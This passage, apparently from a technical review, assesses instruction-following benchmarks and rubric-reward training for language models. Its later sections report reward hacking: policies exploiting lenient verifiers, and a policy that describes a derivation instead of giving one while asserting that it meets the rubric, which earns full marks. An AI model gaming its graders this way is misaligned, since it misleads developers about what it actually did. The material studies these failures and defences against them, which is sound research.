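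The difference of about nine points may not reflect a year's progress, because the two sets of scores come from different judges. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, Gemini 3.5 Flash grades the responses, and each model answers every prompt four times at its highest reasoning effort. Changing only the judge moved ComplexIF scores by up to nine points. The averages may also be calculated differently. He and colleagues give their three categories equal weight, while Mercor appears to count every prompt equally, which would put GPT-5 at 76.7% instead of 77.9%. No model is on both lists, so the scores can't be calibrated against each other. Grading GPT-5's old responses with the new judge would resolve most of this uncertainty with little effort.

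The top scores may also be close to the highest possible given the judge's errors. AdvancedIF has about 7.6 criteria per prompt. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of met criteria, with independent errors, a perfect model scores about 93%. At 2%, it scores about 86%, roughly where the leaders are now. Surge AI argues that the best models have largely mastered the simple, explicit constraints in AdvancedIF. That may well be right, but people would need to recheck a sample of the remaining failures to confirm it.

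### MultiChallenge and its changing judge

Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* tests four abilities that AdvancedIF's carried-context prompts also cover: retaining instructions, recalling details, editing versions of a text and staying consistent. A system of language models drafted the conversations, and human annotators edited or discarded them. A conversation stayed in the benchmark only if at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed it.

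Each of the 273 conversations has a single yes-or-no question that the judge can answer from the final response alone. For example, if a user mentioned a nut allergy several turns ago and now wants desserts, the judge is asked whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Judges using these questions agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% for judges that received only the raw conversation, possibly because those judges missed the same details as the models they were grading.

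MultiChallenge has one criterion per prompt, so its task and criterion pass rates are equal. An 80% task pass rate there is a weaker result than 80% on AdvancedIF, where a response has to meet all seven or eight criteria. The single criterion also doesn't test whether the response follows the other instructions in the conversation.

MultiChallenge scores from before February 2026 aren't comparable with newer ones, because Scale switched the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised 54 ambiguous tasks, about a fifth of the total (Gupta and Siegel, 2026, *MultiChallenge Update*). When Scale re-ran the leading models, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 65.7%, just ahead of two GPT-5 models. Gupta and Siegel wondered whether 66% might be a soft ceiling for current methods, but by late 2026 Scale Labs listed three models above it: GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95% ± 4.16, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70% ± 5.30 and Muse Spark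 at 75.52% ± 4.05. Scale has announced no further change of judge, so most of this improvement is probably real.

Gupta and Siegel found uneven progress across the four abilities. Gemini 3 Pro scored 82% on recalling details, while no model scored above 57.5% on editing through several versions.

Scale ranks a model below another only if their intervals don't overlap. By that rule all three leaders tie for first, because GPT 6.1 Sol's lower bound of 77.8% is below Muse Spark's upper bound of 79.6%. Kimi K2.5's interval is only ±0.46 points, though sampling 273 conversations would give almost ±6. The intervals presumably measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, and so leave out the variation that comes from which conversations are in the test.

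On the spring leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without reasoning and 37.2% with reasoning at maximum effort. Reasoning raised or maintained scores in almost every other case, so this drop of about 19 points looks like a problem with settings. Responses may have been cut short, or the judge may have been unable to read them properly.

### The ComplexConstraints leaderboard

Scores on ComplexConstraints rose very quickly in 2026. Mehta and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard of 3 June, when Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a task pass rate of 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 38.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 36.9%. Five of the 18 models scored below 5%. By about the end of November, the top of Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page read:

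| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 73.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 72.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 70.9% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 70.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.3% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 70.1% |

With 75 prompts, each score has a sampling interval of about ±10 points, so the order of these six scores means very little. The gain since June is far too large to be chance, but it is smaller when measured per criterion. With about 21 criteria per prompt, and assuming failures are independent, the rise in task pass rate from 40.4% to 73.7% corresponds to a rise from 95.7% to 98.5% in criteria met, or from missing about one criterion in 23 to missing about one in 70.

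This assumes that Surge graded both sets of models the same way, which can't be checked by comparing scores because the June and November lists have no model in common. On Surge's chart-reading benchmark, GPT 6 Astra scored 71.0% in an earlier version of the page and 88.6% in the later one, with the same reasoning setting, so Surge must have changed the questions, the grading or the way it ran the model. On ComplexConstraints, the three models that appear in both of those versions kept exactly the same scores. This suggests that scoring was consistent during the autumn, but the comparison doesn't cover the summer.

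### Filters that favour or punish a model

AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge keep prompts that models failed, and ComplexIF keeps prompts that a model solved. Both kinds of filter distort comparisons involving the model used for filtering.

Suppose two equally good models each fail 30 of 100 prompts, and both fail 15 of the same ones. If a benchmark keeps only the 30 prompts the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second 50%. If it keeps only the 70 the first model solved, the scores are 100% and 79%. Real models vary from one attempt to the next, so the gaps are smaller in practice, but they go in the same direction.

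Scale Labs acknowledges that MultiChallenge is biased against the six models used to select its conversations. Those models are now old, so the bias matters less for the current leaders than it did at launch, but newer models from the same developers may share some of their weaknesses. Mercor notes a similar problem in an OpenAI medical benchmark, whose examples were selected to be hard for OpenAI's own models.

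In ComplexIF, the bias favours Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the rubric split, filtered it and came first on it. Opus led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.6 points, a gap small enough that the filtering could have produced it. The choice of filtering model also changes how hard the tasks are. On the verifiable split, almost every model scored higher on the tasks filtered by Opus than on those filtered by GPT-5.4, by as much as 12 points. A fairer design would filter with several models, or with one that isn't in the comparison.

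### Contamination

Anyone can download AdvancedIF, MultiChallenge and the ComplexConstraints benchmark, so their prompts and rubrics can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. Training on a rubric exposes the model to the rubric author's expectations, including requirements that aren't in the prompt.

One way to check whether a model has already seen a benchmark's tasks is to add new, unpublished ones. Mercor has done this for several other benchmarks. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 95.4% to 67.7% on a test of finding information online, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same on both versions of a coding test. A fall may mean that the model had seen the public tasks, or just that the new ones are harder. Mercor hasn't extended AdvancedIF. ComplexIF has the advantage that its pipeline can produce new tasks whenever the old ones leak.

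### Scores and satisfied users

Papers on these benchmarks report whether judges agree with human labels or with one another, but not whether people are happier with responses from higher-scoring models. A model could easily score higher without satisfying people more. In one ComplexIF task, a user wants a "timeless and elegant" poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and opened the next with "Sea-light". The checking program failed it, though a reader might well have thought it the best line in the poem.

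The Antidote ranking on Surge's page provides a partial check on rubric scores. It comes from doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts, who read answers to everyday questions in full and check the details. Seventeen models appear on both Antidote and the June ComplexConstraints list, and their ranks on the two have a Spearman correlation of about 0.95. Most of the agreement comes from the wide spread between strong and weak models. Among the top seven on ComplexConstraints, the correlation is only about 0.36. Of these seven, GPT-5.5 ranks second on ComplexConstraints but last on Antidote. Rubric scores can evidently separate good models from poor ones, but they are a weak guide to which good models people will prefer.

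Even this comparison uses different prompts and expert graders, and Surge runs both rankings. A direct test would have the people who wrote the requests rate each response without seeing the rubric, then measure how often they preferred the response with the higher rubric score.

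## What training on rubric rewards has gained

Developers have trained models of very different sizes on rubric rewards, with different data and formulas. The table lists the main published runs for instruction following.

| Run | Starting model | Training data | Verifier | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIFL | Llama 4 Maverick | About 10,000 prompts, generated rubrics | Fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick | All-or-nothing |
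| ComplexConstraints | Qwen3-4B with reasoning | About 900 single-turn prompts, expert rubrics | GPT-5 mini | Fractional |
| Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air-Base after three earlier training stages | 14,000 single-turn prompts and 13,000 conversations, generated criteria | Programs and a language model | All-or-nothing |
| Autorubric | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 321 AdvancedIF prompts, expert rubrics | Gemini 3 Flash | Fractional |
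| Checklists | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WildChat instructions, generated rubrics | Qwen2.5-72B and programs | Weighted score that picks the better of two responses |
| STAIF | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Tulu3-8B-SFT | 31,000 instructions, generated constraints | Programs | Fractional, for constraints a program can check |

Three of the teams tested their models on both AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge. These are the scores before and after training, in per cent:

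| Run | AdvancedIF | MultiChallenge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIFL | 51.4 → 58.1 | 37.4 → 40.3 | 89.9 → 90.0 |
| ComplexConstraints | 28.2 → 36.6 | 41.1 → 51.2 | Not reported |
| Rufus-Air | 45.5 → 62.9 | 31.1 → 55.8 | 90.5 → 94.5 |

All three models improved on both benchmarks. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the rubrics.

### RIFL on Llama 4 Maverick

He and colleagues kept the verifier frozen while they trained the policy, and used a different model, o3-mini, for the final scoring. This makes it less likely that the gains came from exploiting flaws in the verifier, although o3-mini could share some of those flaws. The largest gain was on system prompts, from 42.4% to 51.5%.

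The 6.7-point gain on AdvancedIF is probably real, because with 1,645 prompts, chance in which prompts were chosen could produce a difference of only about 3.4 points between two models. The MultiChallenge gain is much less certain, since it amounts to about eight of the 273 conversations. The model already scored 90% on IFEval, so it had little room to improve there.

The training did not visibly harm general chat. In Arena Hard, a judge compares a model's answers to difficult open-ended requests with those of a reference model. The trained model's win rate rose from 84.8% to 88.8% on the first version of the benchmark and from 30.9% to 31.7% on the second. The main results include no tests of mathematics or coding.

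RIFL rewards a response only if it meets every criterion, which is also how AdvancedIF scores responses. When the reward was instead the fraction of criteria met, the same method raised the average score by only 2.2 points, so about two-thirds of the main reported gain depended on matching the reward to the benchmark's measure. That match is fine if users need every instruction followed. But He and colleagues don't report the share of individual criteria met, so the model may have become better at meeting the last few criteria in nearly correct responses without following many more instructions overall.

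All the experiments used the same model, and each was run once. No comparison run trained that model on the same prompts in another way, so part of the gain could come from practice on 10,000 suitable prompts under any sensible reward.

### Nine hundred expert prompts

Mehta and colleagues trained a far smaller model on less than a tenth as many prompts. Its criterion pass rate rose from 57.9% to 73.4% on a held-out tenth of the ComplexConstraints training set. They compare this with 73.9% for a Qwen3 model about 60 times as large without this training. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because it reasons before answering and the large one, an Instruct version, probably doesn't.

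The held-out score is also the least independent of their results, because experts wrote the training and test rubrics through the same process and the score measures the same quantity as the reward. Mehta and colleagues name outside judges for the other benchmarks but not for this one, so GPT-5 mini may have graded both training and test. Because the rubrics are so long, the model could pass 73.4% of the criteria and still give very few fully correct responses. The paper doesn't give the task pass rate.

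The gains on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge are better evidence. Other judges scored them, and AdvancedIF gives no partial credit, so the fractional reward did not train the policy on the benchmark's own measure. Mehta and colleagues note that their 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF is larger than RIFL's, but call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled". Even "suggestive" may be too strong, because their model started at 28%, where many easy mistakes probably remained, while RIFL's started at 51%.

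This was also a single run. The experts had prepared a reference response for every prompt, so fine-tuning the same model on those responses would have been an easy and informative comparison.

### Why single-turn training helps in conversations

The ComplexConstraints training prompts contain no conversations, yet the model became much better at handling conversations. On MultiChallenge, its score rose from 23.6% to 45.7% for retaining instructions, from 33.5% to 44.0% for staying consistent, and from 59.5% to 65.3% for recalling details. Mehta and colleagues don't give a separate score for the fourth ability, editing a text through several versions. The pattern is weaker on AdvancedIF, where the model's score rose 12.4 points for system prompts but 7.1 for context carried over from earlier turns, only slightly more than the 6.0 for single requests.

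Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep track of many requirements, and that this skill works the same way whether the requirements come in one message or over ten turns. They haven't tested this, but the AdvancedIF results partly fit it. If criteria fail independently, the gains correspond to 28% fewer failed criteria on system prompts, which have the longest rubrics, compared with 16% on instructions carried over from earlier turns and 14% on single requests.

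The format of the benchmarks probably makes transfer easier. The earlier replies are fixed, so the model receives the conversation as one long text with instructions scattered through it, which is fairly similar to a single prompt dense with instructions.

Reasoning may also play a part, since a policy that learns to list the requirements before answering can do so wherever they appear. In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, instruction-following training produced larger gains when the model had already been through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The difference was especially large on AdvancedIF.

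There is also evidence that the transfer has little to do with rubrics, because reinforcement learning of almost any kind seems to have helped. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward. Its MultiChallenge score rose from 40.2% to 44.5% with an ordinary rubric reward, 45.4% with programs that check format, and 45.7% with a preference model.

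A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training one copy of a model on prompts with three criteria each and another on prompts with 20, keeping the total number of criteria equal. If tracking many requirements is the skill that transfers, the prompts with 20 criteria should produce larger gains in conversations.

### Rufus-Air and its effect on reasoning

Amazon's model has 106 billion parameters, with 12 billion active per token. Before the instruction-following stage, it had gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding. Each single-turn prompt has two to six constraints that programs check. In the conversations, a language model plays a user who tries to make the assistant fail by adding instructions, revising old ones and introducing distractions. The team dropped prompts that the policy passed more than 80% of the time and those that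 a stronger model failed four times in a row.

After 90 steps of GRPO, the AdvancedIF score rose by 17.4 points and the MultiChallenge score by 24.7. IFBench rose from 63.8% to 77.8%. These are the largest gains of the three runs, and chance can't explain them. But the training data closely resemble the tests, with conversations that contain layered and revised instructions and, in some cases, system prompts that the user challenges. The reward also matches AdvancedIF's measure, as it did in RIFL. The team trained on the programmatic and conversational data together, so the results don't separate their effects.

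The stage had no clear effect on reasoning. On AIME 25, a mathematics competition, the score fell from 87.6% to 86.4%. This may be noise, because the competition has only 30 problems and repeated tests of an earlier version of the model differed by as much as 4.6 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 67.9% to 71.1%. That may also be noise, because the same trained model scored 73.4% in the team's next set of results.

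Responses became shorter during training, from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600, including reasoning. The team attributes the shorter final answers to its rule that criteria cover only what a response must do. When it added optional criteria, for a total of about ten per prompt, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers that touched on as many criteria as possible.

The team didn't measure creative writing before and after this stage. Several stages later, the model scored 38.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 60.3% for GLM-4.5-Air, which another developer trained from the same base model. A final round of reinforcement learning with a preference model raised the score to 53.0%. It isn't clear which stage caused the deficit, but the team evidently didn't rely on rubrics for creative writing.

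### A small run on AdvancedIF itself

Rao and Callison-Burch used their Autorubric software to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 321 of AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts, keeping the other 81 for validation. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The run took 50 steps, or five passes over the data, and the verifier cost about $12.

The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the model on the validation prompts every five steps and reported the best of the ten results, which came at step 25. By then the average share of criteria met had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses from 21 to 30 out of 81. The responses were also a third shorter.

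Picking the best of ten results inflates the gain. The published effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017. If training had achieved nothing, the best of ten independent results would still show a gain of about 0.026 on average:

$$1.54 \times 0.017 \approx 0.026$$

Results from neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but it could account for a good part of the 0.039. On newly generated responses graded by GPT-5.4 mini, the gain was 0.023. Neither this gain nor the change on IFEval was statistically significant. The run shows that a rubric reward takes few resources to try, but it is weak evidence that the reward works, and the paper states that there was no independent test set.

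### Checklists against preference models

None of these four runs compares rubrics with another kind of reward. Viswanathan and colleagues did so in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Before training, the team sampled two responses to each instruction and used different methods to decide which was better. For checklists, it kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion.

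The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Skywork and ArmoRM are preference models, and the 72-billion-parameter judge also scored the checklists. The FollowBench and IFEval figures are shares of responses that meet every constraint, and the InFoBench figures are shares of requirements met. The last two columns are win rates.

| Training signal | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
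|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Imitating the 72B model | 69.9 | 73.5 | 64.1 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 70.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without checklists | 70.3 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only signal that didn't lower any of these scores. They did best on all three tests of detailed instructions, though their lead on InFoBench was very small and they brought no real gain on IFEval. Skywork, the preference model, did better on general chat, clearly so on AlpacaEval, and would have been the better choice for a developer who cares mostly about pleasant answers to open questions.

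The most useful comparison is with the policy trained on the judge's overall scores, without checklists, because the same model did the grading. Part of the difference came from the programs that checked some of the checklist items. But even without those programs, the checklist policy met every constraint on 73.8% of FollowBench prompts, compared with 70.3% for the policy trained on overall scores. Splitting the request into criteria therefore seems to have helped in itself. The gain was also larger for harder requests, with the FollowBench score rising by 1.2 points for requests with one constraint and 7.4 points for those with five.

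On the base Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, checklist training reached 51.7% on FollowBench, below the 55.8% from ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat responses. The advantage of checklists over preference models also might not carry over to GRPO. DPO uses responses sampled in advance, so the policy had little opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the judge, whereas GRPO gives it many more opportunities.

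### STAIF and fine-tuning on the same data

Hong and colleagues provide the best comparison with plain fine-tuning. Their method, STAIF, treats soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, separately from hard ones, such as valid JSON. In the first stage, a language model writes one response to the full instruction and one to each of three altered versions, which have half of the soft constraints removed, all removed, or all reversed. The policy learns to prefer the first response to the other three. The second stage uses GRPO with a fractional reward from programs that check the hard constraints.

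The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways on the same data. The table gives strict task pass rates on IFEval and IFBench, and the share of CFBench instructions followed completely.

| Training method | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 69.4% | 24.4% | 44% |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 75.8% | 29.2% | 44% |
| DPO | 78.1% | 35.2% | 45% |
| DPO then GRPO, all constraints in both | 84.5% | 41.1% | Not reported |
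| STAIF | 87.0% | 44.2% | 51% |

STAIF beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on the two benchmarks scored by programs. Separating soft and hard constraints accounts for about 3 points of that margin. On CFBench, which also covers soft constraints, STAIF led by 7 points. With the other starting model, Tulu3-8B-SFT, it led by only 2 points, scoring 35% to fine-tuning's 33%.

The team used IFEval to choose when to stop training, so the IFEval scores are not an independent test. IFBench is better evidence because most of its constraints are unlike those in the training data. But programs compute both the reward and the IFBench score, so the result is better evidence about programmatic rewards than about rubrics with judged criteria.

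Scores on mathematics, knowledge and general conversation stayed level or rose, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the damage that programmatic rewards can do.

### Programs, preference models and rubrics from one starting point

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the damage in five small-model set-ups trained only on programmatic checks. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of answer quality, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. On three rubric benchmarks, including the single requests in AdvancedIF, the models scored higher than before training in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B's AdvancedIF score fell from 18.1% to 12.4%.

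The same team found that leading models often answer a request well on its own but badly when a constraint is added. A general conversation test like the one Hong and colleagues used wouldn't reveal this, because its requests don't include such constraints.

Yoon and colleagues also repaired much of the damage without a rubric. Their method adds a small bonus when the original model assigns a response about the same probability as its own usual answers to the bare request, and removes the reward if the response is suspiciously predictable. The models then improved in 40 of the 45 comparisons, and quality returned to 4.59, but the IFBench score reached only 34.6%. The method is a serious alternative to rubrics because it needs no judge, but the main experiments don't compare the two.

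Zhang and colleagues make the most direct comparison of rewards, starting all their policies from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B. The AdvancedIF figures are criterion pass rates, and the two Arena-Hard columns cover hard prompts and creative writing.

| Reward | IFEval | AdvancedIF | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.0 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
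| Programs | 89.4 | 81.7 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Preference model with length penalty | 79.6 | 83.1 | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary rubrics | 80.4 | 81.2 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| QUBRIC | 82.3 | 84.2 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Ordinary rubrics left the policy slightly worse on all four measures. QUBRIC also uses a rubric reward, but it changes the prompts first. It has several strong models answer each open-ended question, picks out key points from their answers, and rewrites the question as a specific scenario that those points resolve. The rubric lists what a strong answer contains that the policy's own answer lacks. Finally, QUBRIC keeps only the prompts that the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time.

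This counts against rubric rewards on vague questions such as "explain machine learning", which give a generator little information, but it is less relevant to requests that state ten conditions. The AdvancedIF scores also lie within 3 points of each other, and the benchmark somewhat favors QUBRIC because its scoring resembles QUBRIC's reward, a weighted share of criteria met. Without the length penalty, the preference model came within 0.1 points of QUBRIC on AdvancedIF, but its answers grew so long that its score on hard prompts fell sharply to 25.8.

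### Which reward to use, and what nobody has compared

Rubric rewards have a modest advantage over preference models on requests with many explicit constraints, though the evidence comes mainly from the checklist experiments. Preference models still look better for general chat. Programs are the best reward for constraints they can check, but they need to be paired with another reward that keeps the content of the answer from getting worse. Criteria scored by a judge can do this, as VerIF's combined verifier showed on CFBench.

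The evidence that rubric rewards work better than plain fine-tuning is the weakest. STAIF did better than fine-tuning, but its reward came from programs. Training with checklists did worse than fine-tuning on FollowBench when the model had no earlier instruction training. In the medical experiments, where some rubric rewards made answers worse, imitating good answers also led to more appropriate advice.

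Neither the RIFL nor the ComplexConstraints results include an experiment that trains on rubrics without reinforcement learning, which would be the most useful one to add. The policy would answer each training prompt 16 times, the verifier would pick out the responses that meet every criterion, and the developer would fine-tune the policy on those. The prompts, rubrics and verifier would be the same as in GRPO, so any difference in results would come from the reinforcement learning. The experiment would cost less than the original runs.

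Repeating each run with different random seeds would show whether gains of two or three points mean anything.

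## How models exploit rubric rewards and how to catch it

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without doing more of what users asked. In the first, the verifier passes a criterion that the response fails. For example, if a rubric bans Beatles songs, a response might list "Here Comes the Sun" without naming the artist, and the verifier might not recognise it as a Beatles song. In the second, the verifier applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important. The song rubric, for instance, has no criterion about crediting the right artists. *CARE* (2026), a method for updating rubrics during training, divides this second problem into loopholes in existing criteria and bad habits that no criterion covers.

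The reward rises in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the reward alone which of the two failures has occurred, or whether the model has really improved. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately.

### Counting false credits

The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub and a weighted fractional reward. For each subject, it ran the same training once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Judged by the panel's majority vote, GPT-4o-mini gave false passes on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria before training began, compared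 with 4.8% and 5.5% for gpt-oss-120b.

To follow what happened during training, the team defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, it looked at the criteria that the verifier had just started to pass and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w \, N J}{\sum w \, N}$$

The sums cover every criterion for 300 test prompts, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the verifier passes the criterion now but failed it at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it.

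Suppose a rubric has eight criteria of equal weight. The verifier passes criteria 1, 2 and 3 at one checkpoint and criteria 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 at the next, so five credits are new. If all three judges reject criteria 4 and 5, two of them reject criterion 6, and all accept 7 and 8, the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. Criterion 6 doesn't count as a false credit because one judge accepted it. Criteria 1 and 2 don't count because they aren't new credits, even if the verifier has been wrong about them from the start.

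With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Using a larger policy didn't help. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak verifier again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the policy has found no new tricks, because a verifier whose verdicts vary at random also produces new credits, and these make up a larger share once real improvement slows. The panel's scores show the damage more directly. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the policy went from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and ended at 27.7%, compared with 31.6% for the policy trained with the strong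 verifier. So the weak verifier wasted a good part of the training, but the final policy still scored well above the untrained one.

Some of the 15% to 21% exploitation rate under the strong verifier may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, since all three judges on the panel must agree that a credit is false. But when they compared each model with medical experts on a separate set of answers, the strong verifier, gpt-oss-120b, did about as well as the individual judges (a macro F1 of 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9). The panel's rejections are therefore not clearly more reliable than the verifier's passes.

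### What the verifiers got wrong

Across the four runs, the team collected 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the verifier had failed, and a smaller model sorted these explanations into types. The original cases are medical and scientific, so the table illustrates each type with an equivalent example from instruction following.

| Error | Share | Equivalent in instruction following |
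|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | A header must be bold, italicized and underlined, and the verifier passes one that is only bold |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | A response must tell the user that it can offer only vegetarian recipes, and the verifier passes one that simply offers a lentil roast |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact requirement | 29.4% | An invitation must end with a riddle about dragons, and the verifier passes a riddle about email |

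The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This makes the errors easier to prepare for, because a developer can write test responses for each type before training and see how many the verifier passes.

Stricter instructions may not be enough to stop a verifier from skipping one of several conditions in a criterion. The grading prompt already required the verifier to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, yet these errors still made up 32.9% of the false credits. Splitting such criteria so that each contains one condition looks more promising, although the study didn't test it.

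A cruder exploit is for the response to claim that it meets the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, observed this when training small models on RubricHub's science questions. In one version, the policy warmed up by imitating answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then trained with reinforcement learning. By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it described a derivation instead of giving one, and added that "The answer is at least 7000 words long" and that the response met the rubric criteria. The verifier gave this response full marks, while a response from a policy with a different warm-up, which wrote out some of the mathematics, scored 0.648.

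The team then instructed the same verifier to regrade the flagged responses and give no credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For its final evaluation, the team used a different judge, required it to quote the text that met each content criterion, and checked the quotes against the response. The quote requirement is a stronger defence than RIFL's added criterion against self-evaluation, because the judge can't quote the required content if the response only claims to include it.

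### A sound verifier with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the second failure in the medical run with the strong verifier. They compared the trained policy's responses with the original model's on 500 prompts, using the same three panel models as judges. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not.

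The judges without a rubric also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy covered more but did worse on everything else, and its average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

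The instructions to the judges probably made the reversal larger. The judges had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That preference is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the style that the rubrics had encouraged. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the judges without a rubric preferred the original model in about 57% of the cases in which neither comparison was a tie.

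Judges without a rubric can also disagree with each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna compared an untrained model with policies trained on a weighted sum. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 93.6%. In science, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1.2%, so a developer using only one judge would have been confident in whichever answer it gave.

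### Criteria that require and criteria that forbid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics caused the decline because they mostly reward answers for including things. They had a language model classify 12,956 medical criteria. Criteria that require something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that forbid something or require the judge to check for errors carried only 8.6%. A rubric's author can easily list facts an answer should contain, but can't list every way it might mislead or ramble.

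During training, the share of requiring criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more requiring criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting these criteria (−0.01), so the longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

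All of this evidence is correlational. The team compared responses to the same prompt at eight points in training, and anything that grows steadily during training will correlate with anything else that does. The policy may have become wordier for another reason, and longer answers would then meet more of the criteria that require something by chance. The team ran each configuration only once and never changed the balance of the rubric while keeping everything else fixed. A direct test would be to train one policy on the original rubrics and another on the same rubrics with more weight on errors and irrelevance.

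The balance can't be the whole explanation, because the ProRubric experiments recovered part of the lost quality by regrouping the same medical criteria. The balance may also matter less in instruction following. In the song rubric, two of the four criteria forbid Beatles songs and repeats, because the user stated both bans. But such a rubric only forbids what the user thought to mention, and users rarely ask a model not to ramble or invent facts.

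### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Many developers cannot afford to run three expensive judges throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no outside judge.

The current policy first answers each test prompt with the rubric in its system prompt. The developer then calculates how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

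$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the answer o, averaged over its tokens. If ℓ is −0.40 with the rubric and −0.55 without it, the gap is −0.15. If the value without the rubric later rises to −0.48, the gap shrinks to −0.08. A gap near zero means that the policy writes similar answers with or without the rubric. The team used ten answers to each of 300 prompts.

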